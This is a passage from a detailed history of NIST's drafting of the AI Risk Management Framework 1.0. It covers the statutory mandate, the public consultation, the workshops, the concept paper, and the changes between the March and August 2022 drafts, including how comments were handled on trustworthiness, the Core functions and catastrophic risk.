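# How NIST Drafted Its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, 2021–2023

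## What Congress asked for and how NIST was placed to do it

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) helps organisations identify, assess and reduce the harm their AI systems could do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, two years after Congress ordered the work. When NIST (2021) announced the project, it promised "a guidance document for voluntary use" by the people who build, use and evaluate AI.

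### NIST and the voluntary framework

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST is the country's measurement laboratory, and its staff work on subjects from quantum science to advanced manufacturing. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which drafted the AI RMF, develops tests and standards for computer systems. NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and later took on face, iris and speaker recognition. In *Trustworthy AI*, her 2022 testimony to a House subcommittee, Elham Tabassi called NIST a "non-regulatory agency" that relies on feedback from government, industry, academia and non-profit groups.

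NIST cannot write binding rules for AI developers. The statute behind the framework also gives it no power to license or certify AI systems, inspect their developers or fine anyone. NIST may do research, publish guidance, build datasets, award grants and take part in standards bodies. Any influence the framework has comes from organisations that choose to use it or other authorities that refer to it.

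By a voluntary framework, NIST means a catalogue of outcomes and ways to reach them. NIST contrasted such a catalogue with "one-size-fits-all requirements" in its request for information, the notice in the Federal Register (2021) that opened the drafting. Each organisation decides which outcomes matter for its own systems and how much risk it will accept. In its answers to common questions, NIST explains that users may also borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them from the Playbook, the online companion that suggests actions for each outcome.

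Tabassi, who led the project, defended this approach in an interview with TIME, *Elham Tabassi* (2023). She argued that face recognition that unlocks a phone carries a very different risk from face recognition in police work, so a single prescriptive measure would fit neither well and could stifle innovation. She also conceded that NIST finds it very hard to measure how people use a voluntary tool, and that it learns of users largely because they come forward.

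In January 2021, the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA* that NIST's cybersecurity work had been enormously influential in the private sector even though it was voluntary. The firm added that NIST's definitions of terms such as bias and transparency could have wider effects if regulators adopted them.

The cybersecurity work is the Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity, usually called the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST first issued in 2014 and updates from time to time. It gives organisations a common set of outcomes for managing the risk of attacks on their computer systems. The Privacy Framework, issued in 2020, does something similar for the privacy risks in an organisation's products and services. Both are voluntary and treat their subject as one part of an organisation's wider risk management, and NIST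 developed both with outside participants. NIST committed to modelling the AI RMF's drafting on the same open process, and it later borrowed much of the Cybersecurity Framework's structure.

NIST's earlier frameworks were only a partial precedent. Stanford's *Response to “Request for Information”*, sent to NIST in 2021, applauded the project but called it a "monumental undertaking". The earlier frameworks had mostly dealt with a single kind of digital risk. AI is a digital technology and runs alongside or inside ordinary software, so Congress had in effect asked for a framework for managing digital risks generally. NIST also acknowledged in the Federal Register notice that defining trustworthiness in ways people could act on and test was still "a work in progress".

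### Section 5301

Section 5301 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 ordered NIST to write the framework. That Act is a division of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, the annual defence policy law, which Congress passed over a presidential veto on January 1, 2021. The "2020" in the title causes confusion, and NIST's web page *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* gives the correct date in one entry and January 1, 2020 in another.

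Most of the Act concerns matters other than the framework, such as research funding, AI education, a White House coordinating office and an advisory committee. Its definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), cover "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" but not "trustworthy". Congress left NIST to define that word, although the framework was to be about trustworthy AI systems.

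The framework provision now stands in the U.S. Code at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1(c). Under it, "not later than 2 years after January 1, 2021", the Director of NIST "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems. The Director must do this with other public and private organisations, including the National Science Foundation, which funds research, and the Department of Energy. Congress then set six requirements for the framework:

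1. It shall identify and provide standards, guidelines, best practices, methods and procedures for developing trustworthy AI systems, for assessing how trustworthy a system is, and for mitigating AI risks.
2. It shall establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. The statute lists safety, security, privacy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability, fairness, bias, ethics, validation and verification, and adds other properties common to all sectors.
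3. It shall provide case studies of the framework in use.
4. It shall align with international standards, "as appropriate".
5. It shall incorporate voluntary consensus standards (those that standards bodies agree through an open process) and industry best practices.
6. It shall not prescribe or require specific information or communications technology products or services.

The statute says the Director "shall work to develop" the framework, which is weaker than the wording in two neighbouring subsections, where the Director "shall" develop guidance on data sharing and best practices for documenting datasets within one year. Read literally, the framework's two-year deadline applies to the effort and perhaps not to a finished document, though Congress may not have meant anything by the difference. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 1, 2022, drops the qualification and says the statute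 directed the agency to develop the framework. Later that year, Tabassi told the House subcommittee that a January 2023 release would be consistent with Congress's direction. Version 1.0 came out 25 days after the two-year mark, which was slightly late if the deadline applied to the finished document but not a breach if it applied only to the effort.

The six requirements also vary in how much they demand. The requirement to "identify and provide" standards and methods is large, because pointing to other people's standards would meet only half of it. The list of properties to define includes both validation and verification, which are familiar engineering terms, and ethics and fairness, which Wiley Rein's lawyers considered outside NIST's usual territory. Case studies were hard to include in a first edition, because nobody could have implemented the framework before it existed. The requirement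 to align with international standards is looser, because it lets NIST judge what is appropriate.

None of the six requirements obliged NIST to set a limit on acceptable risk, name uses of AI that organisations should avoid, or devise a test that a system must pass, though NIST could have offered these as voluntary guidance. How far version 1.0 met the requirements can be judged from the finished text.

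### The other mandates NIST cites

Congress had already given a version of the same order five days earlier, through the appropriations process. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2021* (2020), better known as House Report 116-455, accompanied a July 2020 spending bill and included language on a framework for managing AI risks. President Trump signed the final spending law on December 27, 2020, and the explanatory statement that came with it changed this language. Adria Schwarber's *Final FY21 Appropriations* (2021), written for the American Institute of Physics, explains that such a statement gives agencies policy direction, and that the House report's instructions also apply unless the statement negates them.

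The explanatory statement, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), is mostly about procedure. It directed NIST to set up a "multi-stakeholder process" for an AI Risk Management Framework concerned with the "reliability, robustness, and trustworthiness of AI systems". NIST had 180 days to establish how it would engage outside parties during an effort the appropriators expected to be "multi-year". That period ended in late June 2021, and NIST published its request for information on July 29. Compared with the statement, Section 5301 has much more detail on what the framework should contain and much less on how NIST should consult. Together, the two texts explain why NIST organised the drafting around workshops and rounds of public comment.

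NIST also cites two documents that have a different standing. The 2019 plan for federal engagement in AI standards was NIST's own work, which it issued on August 9 of that year to satisfy an executive order from February. The plan had four recommendations for federal agencies:

- strengthen their knowledge and coordination of AI standards
- promote research on how to build trustworthiness into standards
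- expand partnerships with the private sector
- engage internationally

When NIST appeals to the plan, it is partly relying on its own earlier advice, though the executive order and the House committee's praise give the plan some outside support.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created to advise on AI and national security, published its final report in March 2021. Section 5301 was already law by then, so the report could endorse the project but could not have authorised it. NIST made this distinction in the Federal Register notice, writing that Congress had "directed" the work and that the work was "consistent with" the commission's report and the 2019 plan. The executive summary of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* makes the distinction less clear by grouping the Act, the commission and the plan as sources that "called for" NIST's AI efforts.

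While NIST was drafting the framework, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on August 9, 2022. The act repeated the call for a framework to manage AI risks and added a subsection on testbeds to the same part of the U.S. Code, but it left the six requirements unchanged.

### What the money amounted to

Section 5301 authorised about $391 million over five fiscal years: $64 million for 2021, $70.4 million for 2022, $77.44 million for 2023, $85.18 million for 2024 and $93.7 million for 2025. These sums covered all of NIST's work under the section, including research, datasets and standards, and Congress did not reserve any of the money for the framework.

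The amounts were also only authorised, meaning that Congress had approved the programme to receive them. An agency can spend only what Congress then provides in a separate appropriations law, which may be less.

For 2021, the appropriators gave NIST's research account $788 million and required the agency to spend at least $6.5 million more on AI research than it had in 2020, but they set no total for AI. Schwarber noted that NIST had not reported the 2020 figure in its latest budget justification, so these documents aren't enough to calculate the new total or how close it came to $64 million. Congress paid for the growth in research by cutting construction and maintenance by a third, which kept NIST's overall budget flat at just over $1.03 billion.

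The gap between the funding Congress authorised and the funding it provided probably widened in later years. The authorised amounts kept rising, but Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent in fiscal year 2024 and extended the cut through 2025, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). The signatories argued that this made it harder for NIST to guide AI development. Version 1.0 was already finished by then, so the cut could only have affected NIST's ability to meet its duty to update the framework "periodically".

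### The people who did the work

By January 2021, NIST already had a programme on trustworthy and responsible AI, which it had put together in 2018 and 2019 after what Tabassi described to TIME as an internal competition. She proposed moving "from principles to practice" by finding out what high-level words such as "responsible" and "ethical" would require of an actual system. NIST held workshops on trustworthiness and on bias in August 2020 and on explainable AI in January 2021. It sponsored another at the National Academies in March 2021, and a meeting on AI measurement followed in June. By the time NIST asked the public for advice on the framework, ITL had spent about a year discussing several of the properties on Congress's list with outside specialists.

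Tabassi, an electrical engineer who had worked at NIST since 1999, was ITL's chief of staff and led its trustworthy AI programme during the drafting. She was also the federal government's AI standards coordinator and gathered information on what other agencies needed from AI standards. By October 2023, when she testified to Congress again (*Balancing Knowledge and Governance*), she had become ITL's associate director for emerging technologies. NIST's citation record for version 1.0, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), lists Tabassi as the only author.

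Reva Schwartz, NIST's principal investigator for AI bias, co-wrote a NIST publication on identifying and managing bias. NIST released the final version in March 2022 as guidance connected to the framework. Schwartz explained that, unlike the draft, the final version emphasised the society in which people use an AI system, as well as data and algorithms. Tabassi similarly called AI systems "socio-technical" in her 2022 testimony, meaning that human and organisational factors shape them along with the technology. Jedidiah Bracy, in *Assessing AI's risks and impacts* (2024), also credits Schwartz with helping on the framework, but doesn't specify which parts.

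The rest of the team is harder to identify. Mark Przybocki was the contact for questions about the 2021 request for information, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists him as chief of ITL's Information Access Division. Daniel Atherton, Peter Fontana and Patrick Hall wrote a companion glossary with Schwartz in March 2023, according to NIST's list of publications. Hall, Jesse Dunietz, Martin Stanley and Kamie Roberts helped write a 2024 supplement on generative AI. Some of them may well have worked on version 1.0, but their work on later documents does not prove it.

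Tabassi told TIME that her team had sought out lawyers, psychologists, sociologists and philosophers as well as engineers, and had held many listening sessions, including some on who is affected by AI.

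## From public questions to a concept paper, July 2021 to January 2022

On July 29, 2021, NIST published a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register that listed twelve topics and gave the public three weeks to reply.

### What NIST asked

Most of the topics were about current practice. NIST asked what organisations found hardest about managing AI risk, how they defined trustworthiness, whether they handled AI risk together with cybersecurity, privacy and safety, and which standards and regulations they worked under. The rest were about the framework itself. NIST asked whether it had chosen the right attributes, how to structure the framework, how the framework could help organisations recruit and keep skilled staff, and how far it should cover governance, including ways for people to complain and obtain redress.

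NIST also gave a working definition of risk management as identifying, assessing, responding to and communicating risks. A response could mean avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting the risk. NIST named eight characteristics of trustworthy AI: accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and the mitigation of harmful bias. It listed transparency, fairness and accountability separately as principles, but did not explain how a principle differed from a characteristic.

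When NIST asked how the framework should be structured, it offered its own Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks as possible models and described their parts, including functions, categories, profiles and tiers. Respondents could propose something else, but those who endorsed this structure were agreeing with an idea NIST had suggested.

After stakeholders asked for more time, NIST moved the deadline from August 19 to September 15 in a second Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). The notice appeared on August 24, after the original deadline had passed, so NIST agreed to treat comments received in between as timely.

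The rest of the timetable slipped too. In August, Tabassi said that version 1.0 could come out by the end of 2022 and that NIST would probably hold a two-day workshop in September, according to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021). NIST held the workshop over three days in October. By then it was aiming to release version 1.0 in early 2023, just after the two-year mark in the statute.

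### The 106 responses

On October 15, NIST published an analysis of the 106 responses it counted. The main themes it identified were the need for shared terms, AI's effects on society, the structure of the framework, governance and metrics. The respondents included companies, trade associations, university researchers, a civil rights group and a professional society of computer scientists.

NIST's own summary is good evidence of what the agency heard and thought worth passing on, but weaker evidence of how respondents were divided. NIST chose the themes, and it had asked about structure, governance and effects on society, so it is unsurprising that people wrote about them. A heading such as "governance" can also cover conflicting requests. The number of responses does not measure what AI developers or the public thought overall, because people chose whether to write, and a trade association's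 letter counts the same as a letter from two individuals.

The disagreements are easier to see in the submissions. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), the software company BlackBerry agreed with NIST's proposed attributes "in every respect" and strongly supported a catalogue of outcomes over uniform requirements. It reasoned that an organisation's effort to manage risk should match the harm its system could do, and that the relevance of each characteristic depends on how people use the system. It recommended sorting systems with a classification from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

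But "catalog of outcomes" was NIST's own phrase from the RFI. Although BlackBerry supported the approach, it also asked NIST to clarify what the catalogues would be.

In *Comments of Color Of Change*, Rejouis (2021) argued on behalf of the civil rights group that firms must stop using any AI system found to discriminate until they have removed the bias. She gave the example of a biracial patient with kidney disease. US patients become eligible for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls below 20. The formula for estimating it gave this patient 17 if he was entered as White and 21 if he was entered as Black. His doctors entered him as Black, so he did not qualify. Rejouis used the case to argue that letting humans override an algorithm is not enough protection. She also wanted developers and users to share liability, and federal auditors to check the systems, because auditors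 hired by companies might misrepresent the results.

BlackBerry and Color Of Change both wanted organisations to evaluate their systems, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision. With a voluntary catalogue, the company decides which outcomes apply to it. Rejouis told NIST to distrust any claim that the industry could regulate itself. As a non-regulatory agency, NIST could not have done most of what she asked, but it could have listed suspending a discriminatory system as a recommended outcome.

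In their paper *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted a voluntary framework but saw "substantial challenges" in using one to address risks to society. They suggested that NIST coordinate the framework with standards, structured audits or certification before deployment in high-risk settings. They wanted it to encourage organisations to avoid AI systems with unacceptable risks. They also asked NIST to consider threats to democracy, human rights and the environment, as well as global catastrophes.

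The Berkeley group was also concerned that developers usually assess a system for its intended uses, when a system that can do many things will also have uses its designers never planned. The group proposed an "assessment of generality", a check on how widely people could apply or adapt a system. Highly general systems would then get a deeper assessment over a longer period. Englander and Wang (2021) urged NIST to seek out the AI safety research community instead of waiting for it to comment.

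The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2021), a trade group, asked whether NIST was building a framework for trustworthiness or one for risk, and argued that trustworthiness should not serve as a proxy for risk management. An accurate and secure system still carries a high risk if people rely on it for a decision it does not suit. NIST could not choose between trustworthiness and risk because Congress had asked for both in the same sentence.

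### The draft taxonomy and the first workshop

BlackBerry and the Berkeley researchers had both asked NIST to explain how its characteristics differed from its principles. NIST tried to do so in *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, a white paper dated October 15, 2021, which sorted the properties according to how people can judge them.

- **Technical attributes** are accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or security. Developers can measure these with largely automated tests. For example, a model is robust if it works in settings beyond those it was trained on, and testers can check this by counting its errors on new data.
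- **Socio-technical attributes** are explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. These need human judgement. NIST gave the example of medicines, which experts declare safe by standards that depend on the state of the field and on what society expects.
- **Guiding principles** are fairness, accountability and transparency. They express what a society values, and experts have to translate them into technical requirements.

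Under this scheme, engineers had a reason to treat the groups differently. They can, in principle, set a numerical accuracy threshold and use it in many fields, but a privacy threshold depends on the culture and the people concerned. NIST also acknowledged that the properties can conflict, because checking whether a system is fair may require data that some people consider private.

The boundaries between the three groups were still unsettled. NIST's overview placed transparency among the socio-technical attributes, which concern how people perceive AI systems, and privacy among the guiding principles, which reflect broad social values. A few pages later, NIST swapped them. It matched its groups to principles from the OECD, the European Union and a 2020 US executive order on federal use of AI, but did not claim the list was complete.

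The paper came out on Friday, October 15, four days before the workshop it was meant to inform. The workshop ran online from October 19 to 21, with nine panels, according to the agenda from NIST (2021). Don Graves, the deputy secretary of commerce, and Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House science committee, gave opening remarks.

The first day covered the need for a framework and how different industries handle AI risk. Joshua Meltzer of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, moderated a panel on what counts as risk. Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI moderated one on individual sectors, and its speakers included Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance. On the second day, participants discussed the taxonomy and the measurement of trustworthiness. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft led the discussion of technical characteristics, Maggie Little of Georgetown University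 led one on managing trustworthy AI, and Jen Gennai of Google led the panel on governance.

The last two panels dealt with the framework's structure. Naomi Lefkovitz of NIST moderated the first, on lessons from risk frameworks outside AI, and the speakers included Matt Baker of Deloitte. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown, moderated the second, on existing AI frameworks and standards. Its speakers included Taka Ariga of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Two of the event's six outside moderators worked for large AI developers, and one of them ran the session on governance. Civil society and academia also had moderators, so the agenda alone does not suggest that industry controlled the event.

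### The concept paper

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, dated December 13, 2021, was the first outline of the framework. In eight pages, NIST described who the framework was for, what qualities it should have and how its parts would fit together.

NIST named four audiences:

1. people who design or develop AI systems
2. people who use or deploy them
3. people who evaluate or govern them
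4. people who may suffer harm or inequity because of them

Only the first three were "primary" audiences. NIST called the people at risk of harm a "key motivating factor" for the guidance, which makes them more a reason for the framework than its intended readers. It also wrote that all stakeholders should take part in risk management, and that these could include affected communities, "depending on the application".

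NIST defined risk as a combination of an event's probability and its consequences, good as well as bad. This definition lets an organisation weigh the benefits it would lose by not using AI. A group such as Color Of Change, which wanted bias removed before a system went into use, could reasonably worry that benefits to some people would then offset discrimination against others. NIST also included a sentence on catastrophic risks to society, a subject the Berkeley researchers had pressed.

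The eight attributes revised those in the RFI. NIST wanted the framework to have:

1. an open, consensus-driven process for writing and updating it
2. plain language, with enough technical depth for practitioners
3. a common vocabulary for AI risk, including definitions and metrics
4. ease of use, including within an organisation's existing risk management
5. relevance both across technologies and in particular sectors or uses
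6. a risk-based, outcome-focused, cost-effective, voluntary and non-prescriptive approach
7. consistency with other approaches to AI risk, without favouring any one legal regime
8. the flexibility of a "living document" that NIST can readily update

NIST made some substantial changes between the July RFI and the December concept paper. In the RFI, it had promised agreed definitions, "including that of trust and trustworthiness". The matching attribute in the concept paper covered aspects of AI risk and did not mention trustworthiness. This was closer to what ITI had argued for, though ITI's letter may not have been the cause, but further from Section 5301, which required common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. NIST also dropped an explicit promise that the framework would scale to organisations of all sizes. It gave ease of use more prominence, after the Berkeley group had recommended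 making usability an attribute.

### Core, Profiles and Implementation Tiers

As it had hinted in the RFI, NIST borrowed the structure of its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. The Core would list outcomes at three levels of detail: broad functions, categories within them, and specific subcategories. A Profile would adapt the Core to a particular organisation, sector or use, so a bank and a hospital could prioritise different outcomes. Implementation Tiers would help an organisation discuss whether its processes, tools and staff were sufficient for the risks it faced.

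In the concept paper, NIST offered twelve example categories but left the column for subcategories blank. It did not say how many tiers there would be or how they would differ, and it left the tiers out of the initial draft three months later.

The Core had four functions, in this order:

| Function | What the organisation does | Example category |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Establishes the context of the system and lists the risks that arise in it | Understanding the system's capabilities, intended use and expected benefits over the status quo |
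| Measure | Analyses, quantifies or tracks those risks where possible | Assessing how likely events are and what their consequences would be |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and decides how to respond to each | Weighing costs and benefits, including whether to develop or deploy the system at all |
| Govern | Sets the policies, procedures and responsibilities for the other functions | Planning regular reviews of the risk management process, with clear responsibilities |

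Suppose a hospital is considering software that predicts which patients will need intensive care. To map the risks, its staff would record who will use the predictions and for which patients, compare the software with current practice, and list what could go wrong, such as missed warnings for a group that is rare in the training data. They could decide at this point that the hospital does not need the software. To measure the risks, they would test how often the software misses a patient or raises a false alarm, and how serious each error would be. To manage the risks, they might limit the software to adults, require a nurse to check each prediction or decide not to buy it. Under Govern, the hospital would make someone responsible for this work, fund it and schedule later checks.

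NIST put Govern last, arguing that this would emphasise governance as a continual requirement throughout a system's life, though it conceded that governance could have come first. The reasoning is strained, since readers could as easily take the last item for a final step, and NIST later moved Govern to the front.

The functions also show what NIST took from the responses. NIST advised that the Map function be carried out by a diverse, multidisciplinary team "representing multiple departments of the organization" and ideally including outside stakeholders. The UC Berkeley researchers had recommended this in nearly the same words, which NIST softened by adding "sufficiently" and "ideally". The researchers had also asked for complaint and redress mechanisms, independent audits and whistleblower protection. None of these appeared among the four example categories under Govern, although NIST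 itself had raised grievance and redress in the RFI. But the categories were only examples, and NIST invited people to suggest more.

### Questions to reviewers and the January comments

When NIST (2021) announced the concept paper on December 14, it asked for comments by January 25, 2022. The paper put six questions to reviewers:

1. Is the approach generally on the right track?
2. Does the paper describe the scope and audience appropriately?
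3. Does it frame AI risks appropriately?
4. Will the structure of Core, Profiles and Tiers enable users to manage AI risks?
5. Will the proposed functions enable them to do so?
6. What, if anything, is missing?

Several groups were encouraging. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called the paper "an important step in the right direction" in its *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022). University of Cambridge researchers also welcomed it in CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. Letters to agencies often open with such praise, so it is weak evidence that the writers accepted the details. The ACM US Technology Policy Committee, which represents a large society of computing professionals, addressed the six questions in turn and began by saying it understood NIST's wish to allow "flexibility for innovation".

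Industry groups responded too, including the software association BSA (2022) and the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation, in its *Request for Comment on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2022). ITI's objections are clearer because it repeated them in its comments on the initial draft. There it recalled telling NIST that many AI applications, such as those that analyse weather data or look for defects on a factory floor, do not deal with people directly. The criticism was fair, since the concept paper mostly discussed harm to individuals and society, although a bad weather forecast can also hurt people.

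ITI had also asked for more on what happens after an organisation deploys a system. The concept paper covered this stage briefly, listing user feedback, monitoring and decommissioning as example activities. ITI made the same request about both the initial and second drafts.

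## The two drafts of 2022 and what commenters changed

NIST published the initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on March 17, 2022. Commenters had previously had only an outline to respond to. This draft was a full text of 20 pages with a filled-in Core, and comments were due by April 29. The second draft followed on August 18, with 31 pages and a comment deadline of September 29.

NIST held its second workshop on March 29–31, twelve days after releasing the initial draft. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, from the same Berkeley group that had answered the RFI, recalled that speakers from Parity AI and the Future of Life Institute had both argued at the workshop for dealing with risks early, when it costs least. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework*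 (2022) also drew on ideas that people from industry and advocacy groups had presented at NIST's workshop.

In August, NIST wrote that the new draft incorporated "the constructive feedback received", but it did not say which comments led to which changes. Even when a change matches a commenter's request, the idea may have come from another commenter, a workshop or NIST's own staff. The evidence of influence is stronger where NIST adopted a commenter's wording or reasoning, but it still does not prove it.

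### Seven characteristics instead of three classes

The March draft kept the taxonomy from NIST's October 2021 white paper, which divided the properties of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. NIST had still not settled on the guiding principles. The draft's overview listed accountability, fairness and equity, but a few pages later the list included transparency instead of equity.

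Barrett and colleagues replied that the line between technical and socio-technical was "not at all clear-cut". NIST had written that people must use judgement to choose metrics and thresholds for the socio-technical characteristics, but the researchers pointed out that this holds for all three classes. NIST's text supported them, since it called the choice of an accuracy threshold "highly context-dependent".

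In August, NIST abolished the classes and listed seven characteristics. Trustworthy AI is:

1. valid and reliable, which includes accuracy and robustness
2. safe
3. fair, with bias managed
4. secure and resilient
5. transparent and accountable
6. explainable and interpretable
7. privacy-enhanced

NIST also applied its sentence about human judgement to the whole list, as the Berkeley group had suggested. This is the change between the drafts most clearly linked to a particular letter, although NIST had written the sentence itself and other commenters may have made the same point. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) welcomed the removal of the "confusing" split.

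The new list also drew objections. Chris McClean of the consulting firm Avanade, who annotated both drafts, wrote in notes on the second that people and organisations can be accountable but a system cannot, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounded "like a marketing slogan".

MITRE (2022), a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, asked NIST to treat security and resilience separately and say more about attacks on AI. It cited the identity-checking company ID.me, which reported more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification system between June 2020 and January 2021. NIST kept security and resilience under one heading but explained that resilience is the ability to return to normal after an attack, while security also includes avoiding and protecting against attacks.

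NIST dropped the claim in its March draft that trustworthiness and risk are "inversely related". McClean had countered that a driverless car carries more inherent risk than most systems and so needs to be more trustworthy. ITI had already objected in 2021 to treating one as a stand-in for the other. In its August draft, NIST claimed only that making a system more trustworthy can help reduce its risks, which is easier to defend.

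### New definitions of AI and of risk

In March, NIST defined AI as "algorithmic processes that learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner". MITRE objected that this covered only machine learning, so the framework could soon become obsolete. In August, NIST dropped the requirement that a system learn, and its new definition covers any engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

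MITRE got the wider scope it wanted, but NIST adapted the wording from the OECD and a 2022 international standard. Congress had told NIST to align the framework with international standards where appropriate, so it had a reason to make this change even without MITRE's letter.

The definition of risk changed twice. The concept paper had included good consequences as well as bad ones. In March, NIST defined risk by how much an event could negatively affect someone or something, and in August it returned to consequences that "can be positive, negative, or both". MITRE had complained that the March definition had no source, and in August NIST cited a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a circular from the White House budget office. MITRE had also asked NIST to add vulnerability and resilience to the definition, but NIST did not.

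NIST gave less guidance on how much risk is too much. The March draft discussed thresholds, the values at which an organisation has to act. Barrett and colleagues asked for examples, perhaps drawn from the EU's draft AI Act. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) also asked for examples in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford. In the August draft, NIST gave no examples and replaced the discussion of thresholds with one of risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives.

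### A larger Core, with Govern first

The Core grew from 44 subcategories to 60. NIST did not number the subcategories in the March draft, so the count of 44 depends on how one divides the table into rows.

| Function | March: categories | March: subcategories | August: categories | August: subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 13 | 6 | 15 |
| Map | 4 | 16 | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | 3 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
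| Manage | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **16** | **44** | **19** | **60** |

Most of the growth was in Measure, and part of it came from splitting one subcategory into several. In March, a single subcategory covered the measurement of accuracy, reliability, safety, privacy, bias and several other properties. In August, NIST gave most of these their own subcategories. It also added demands, such as assessing the environmental impact of training a model and documenting which risks the organisation will not measure.

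In August, NIST moved Govern to first place, after defending a different order in the concept paper and keeping it in March. It advised most users to put the Govern outcomes in place before starting on Map. MITRE had criticised the March draft for "assuming a governance structure is in place", because many organisations have none. But MITRE had asked for a fuller discussion of governance rather than a new order, and NIST kept the phrase MITRE disliked. The introduction to the August Core still listed the functions in the old order of Map, Measure, Manage and Govern.

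NIST left Implementation Tiers out of the March draft and said it might add them later if stakeholders found them helpful. In a letter from Berkeley, Barrett and colleagues answered that many users would get little value from the tiers and might confuse them with the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act. The tiers did not return in the August draft. The letter may have helped keep them out, but NIST had removed them before it arrived.

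Profiles partly replaced the tiers. In August, NIST described a Current Profile, which records how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile, which records what it wants to achieve. An organisation can compare the two to find gaps, but they don't provide a common scale for judging whether its processes are good enough.

### What happened to the outcomes

The most important rewording concerned whether to go ahead with a system. One outcome in the March draft was that "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks". Ideally, the draft said, an independent third party or experts who had not been the system's front-line developers would judge this in consultation with affected communities.

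NIST divided this outcome between two functions. In Map, it asked organisations to base assessments of "benefits versus impacts" on an analysis of impact, magnitude and likelihood. In Measure, it asked them to involve independent assessors or internal experts who had not been front-line developers, or both.

Under the March wording, an organisation achieved the outcome only if the benefits really were greater, whereas under the August wording a careful comparison is enough, even if it finds that they are not. The August draft also dropped the preference for an outside judge that "ideally" had implied. But it applies to regular assessments rather than a single judgement, which went some way towards meeting MITRE's request for independent review throughout the framework.

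NIST weakened other outcomes as well. Under the March draft, executives were to treat decisions about developing and deploying AI as ultimately their responsibility. The August draft limited this to decisions about the associated risks. NIST also dropped an outcome that would have empowered teams to decide "if and how" to develop and deploy a system.

In Measure and Manage, NIST replaced "enumerated" risks with "the most significant risks". UC Berkeley objected that organisations might then ignore lesser risks that they could reduce cheaply. It preferred that they choose a response to every risk they identify, even if that response is to accept the risk.

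In its March 2022 draft, NIST asked organisations to measure safety. In the August draft, it asked them to demonstrate that a deployed product is safe. UC Berkeley pointed out that "deployed" could suggest testing only after release and asked NIST to fix the wording.

NIST also added "pro-innovation" to the framework's attributes, between "resource-efficient" and "voluntary", without explaining why. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) had approvingly quoted NIST's statement that managing AI risks would create opportunities for innovation. The quotation is consistent with the addition but does not show that the Chamber asked for it.

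### Catastrophic risk

In 2021, the Berkeley researchers had asked NIST to consider global catastrophes. In its concept paper that December, NIST advised readers to consider the combined risk from unlikely but very harmful events. It also mentioned "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend.

NIST left this passage out of the March draft but kept some related material, including large-scale damage to the financial system as an example of harm and a remark that hidden risks may grow as AI systems evolve.

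Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley asked NIST on April 28 to restore the passage, and Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI did the same a day later. The Berkeley group worried about general-purpose models such as GPT-3 because many applications can depend on one model, so a flaw could cause failures in several critical fields at once. GovAI argued that a catastrophe deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Both groups proposed the same place for the passage and cited the same precedent, a NIST guide to risk assessment whose severity scale already includes catastrophic effects. Because the letters have so much in common, they are weaker evidence of broad demand than two unrelated requests would be.

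In August, NIST added a new passage instead of restoring the old one. It covered systems that present the highest risk, such as those where negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. NIST wrote that work on these systems and their use "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has reduced the risks enough.

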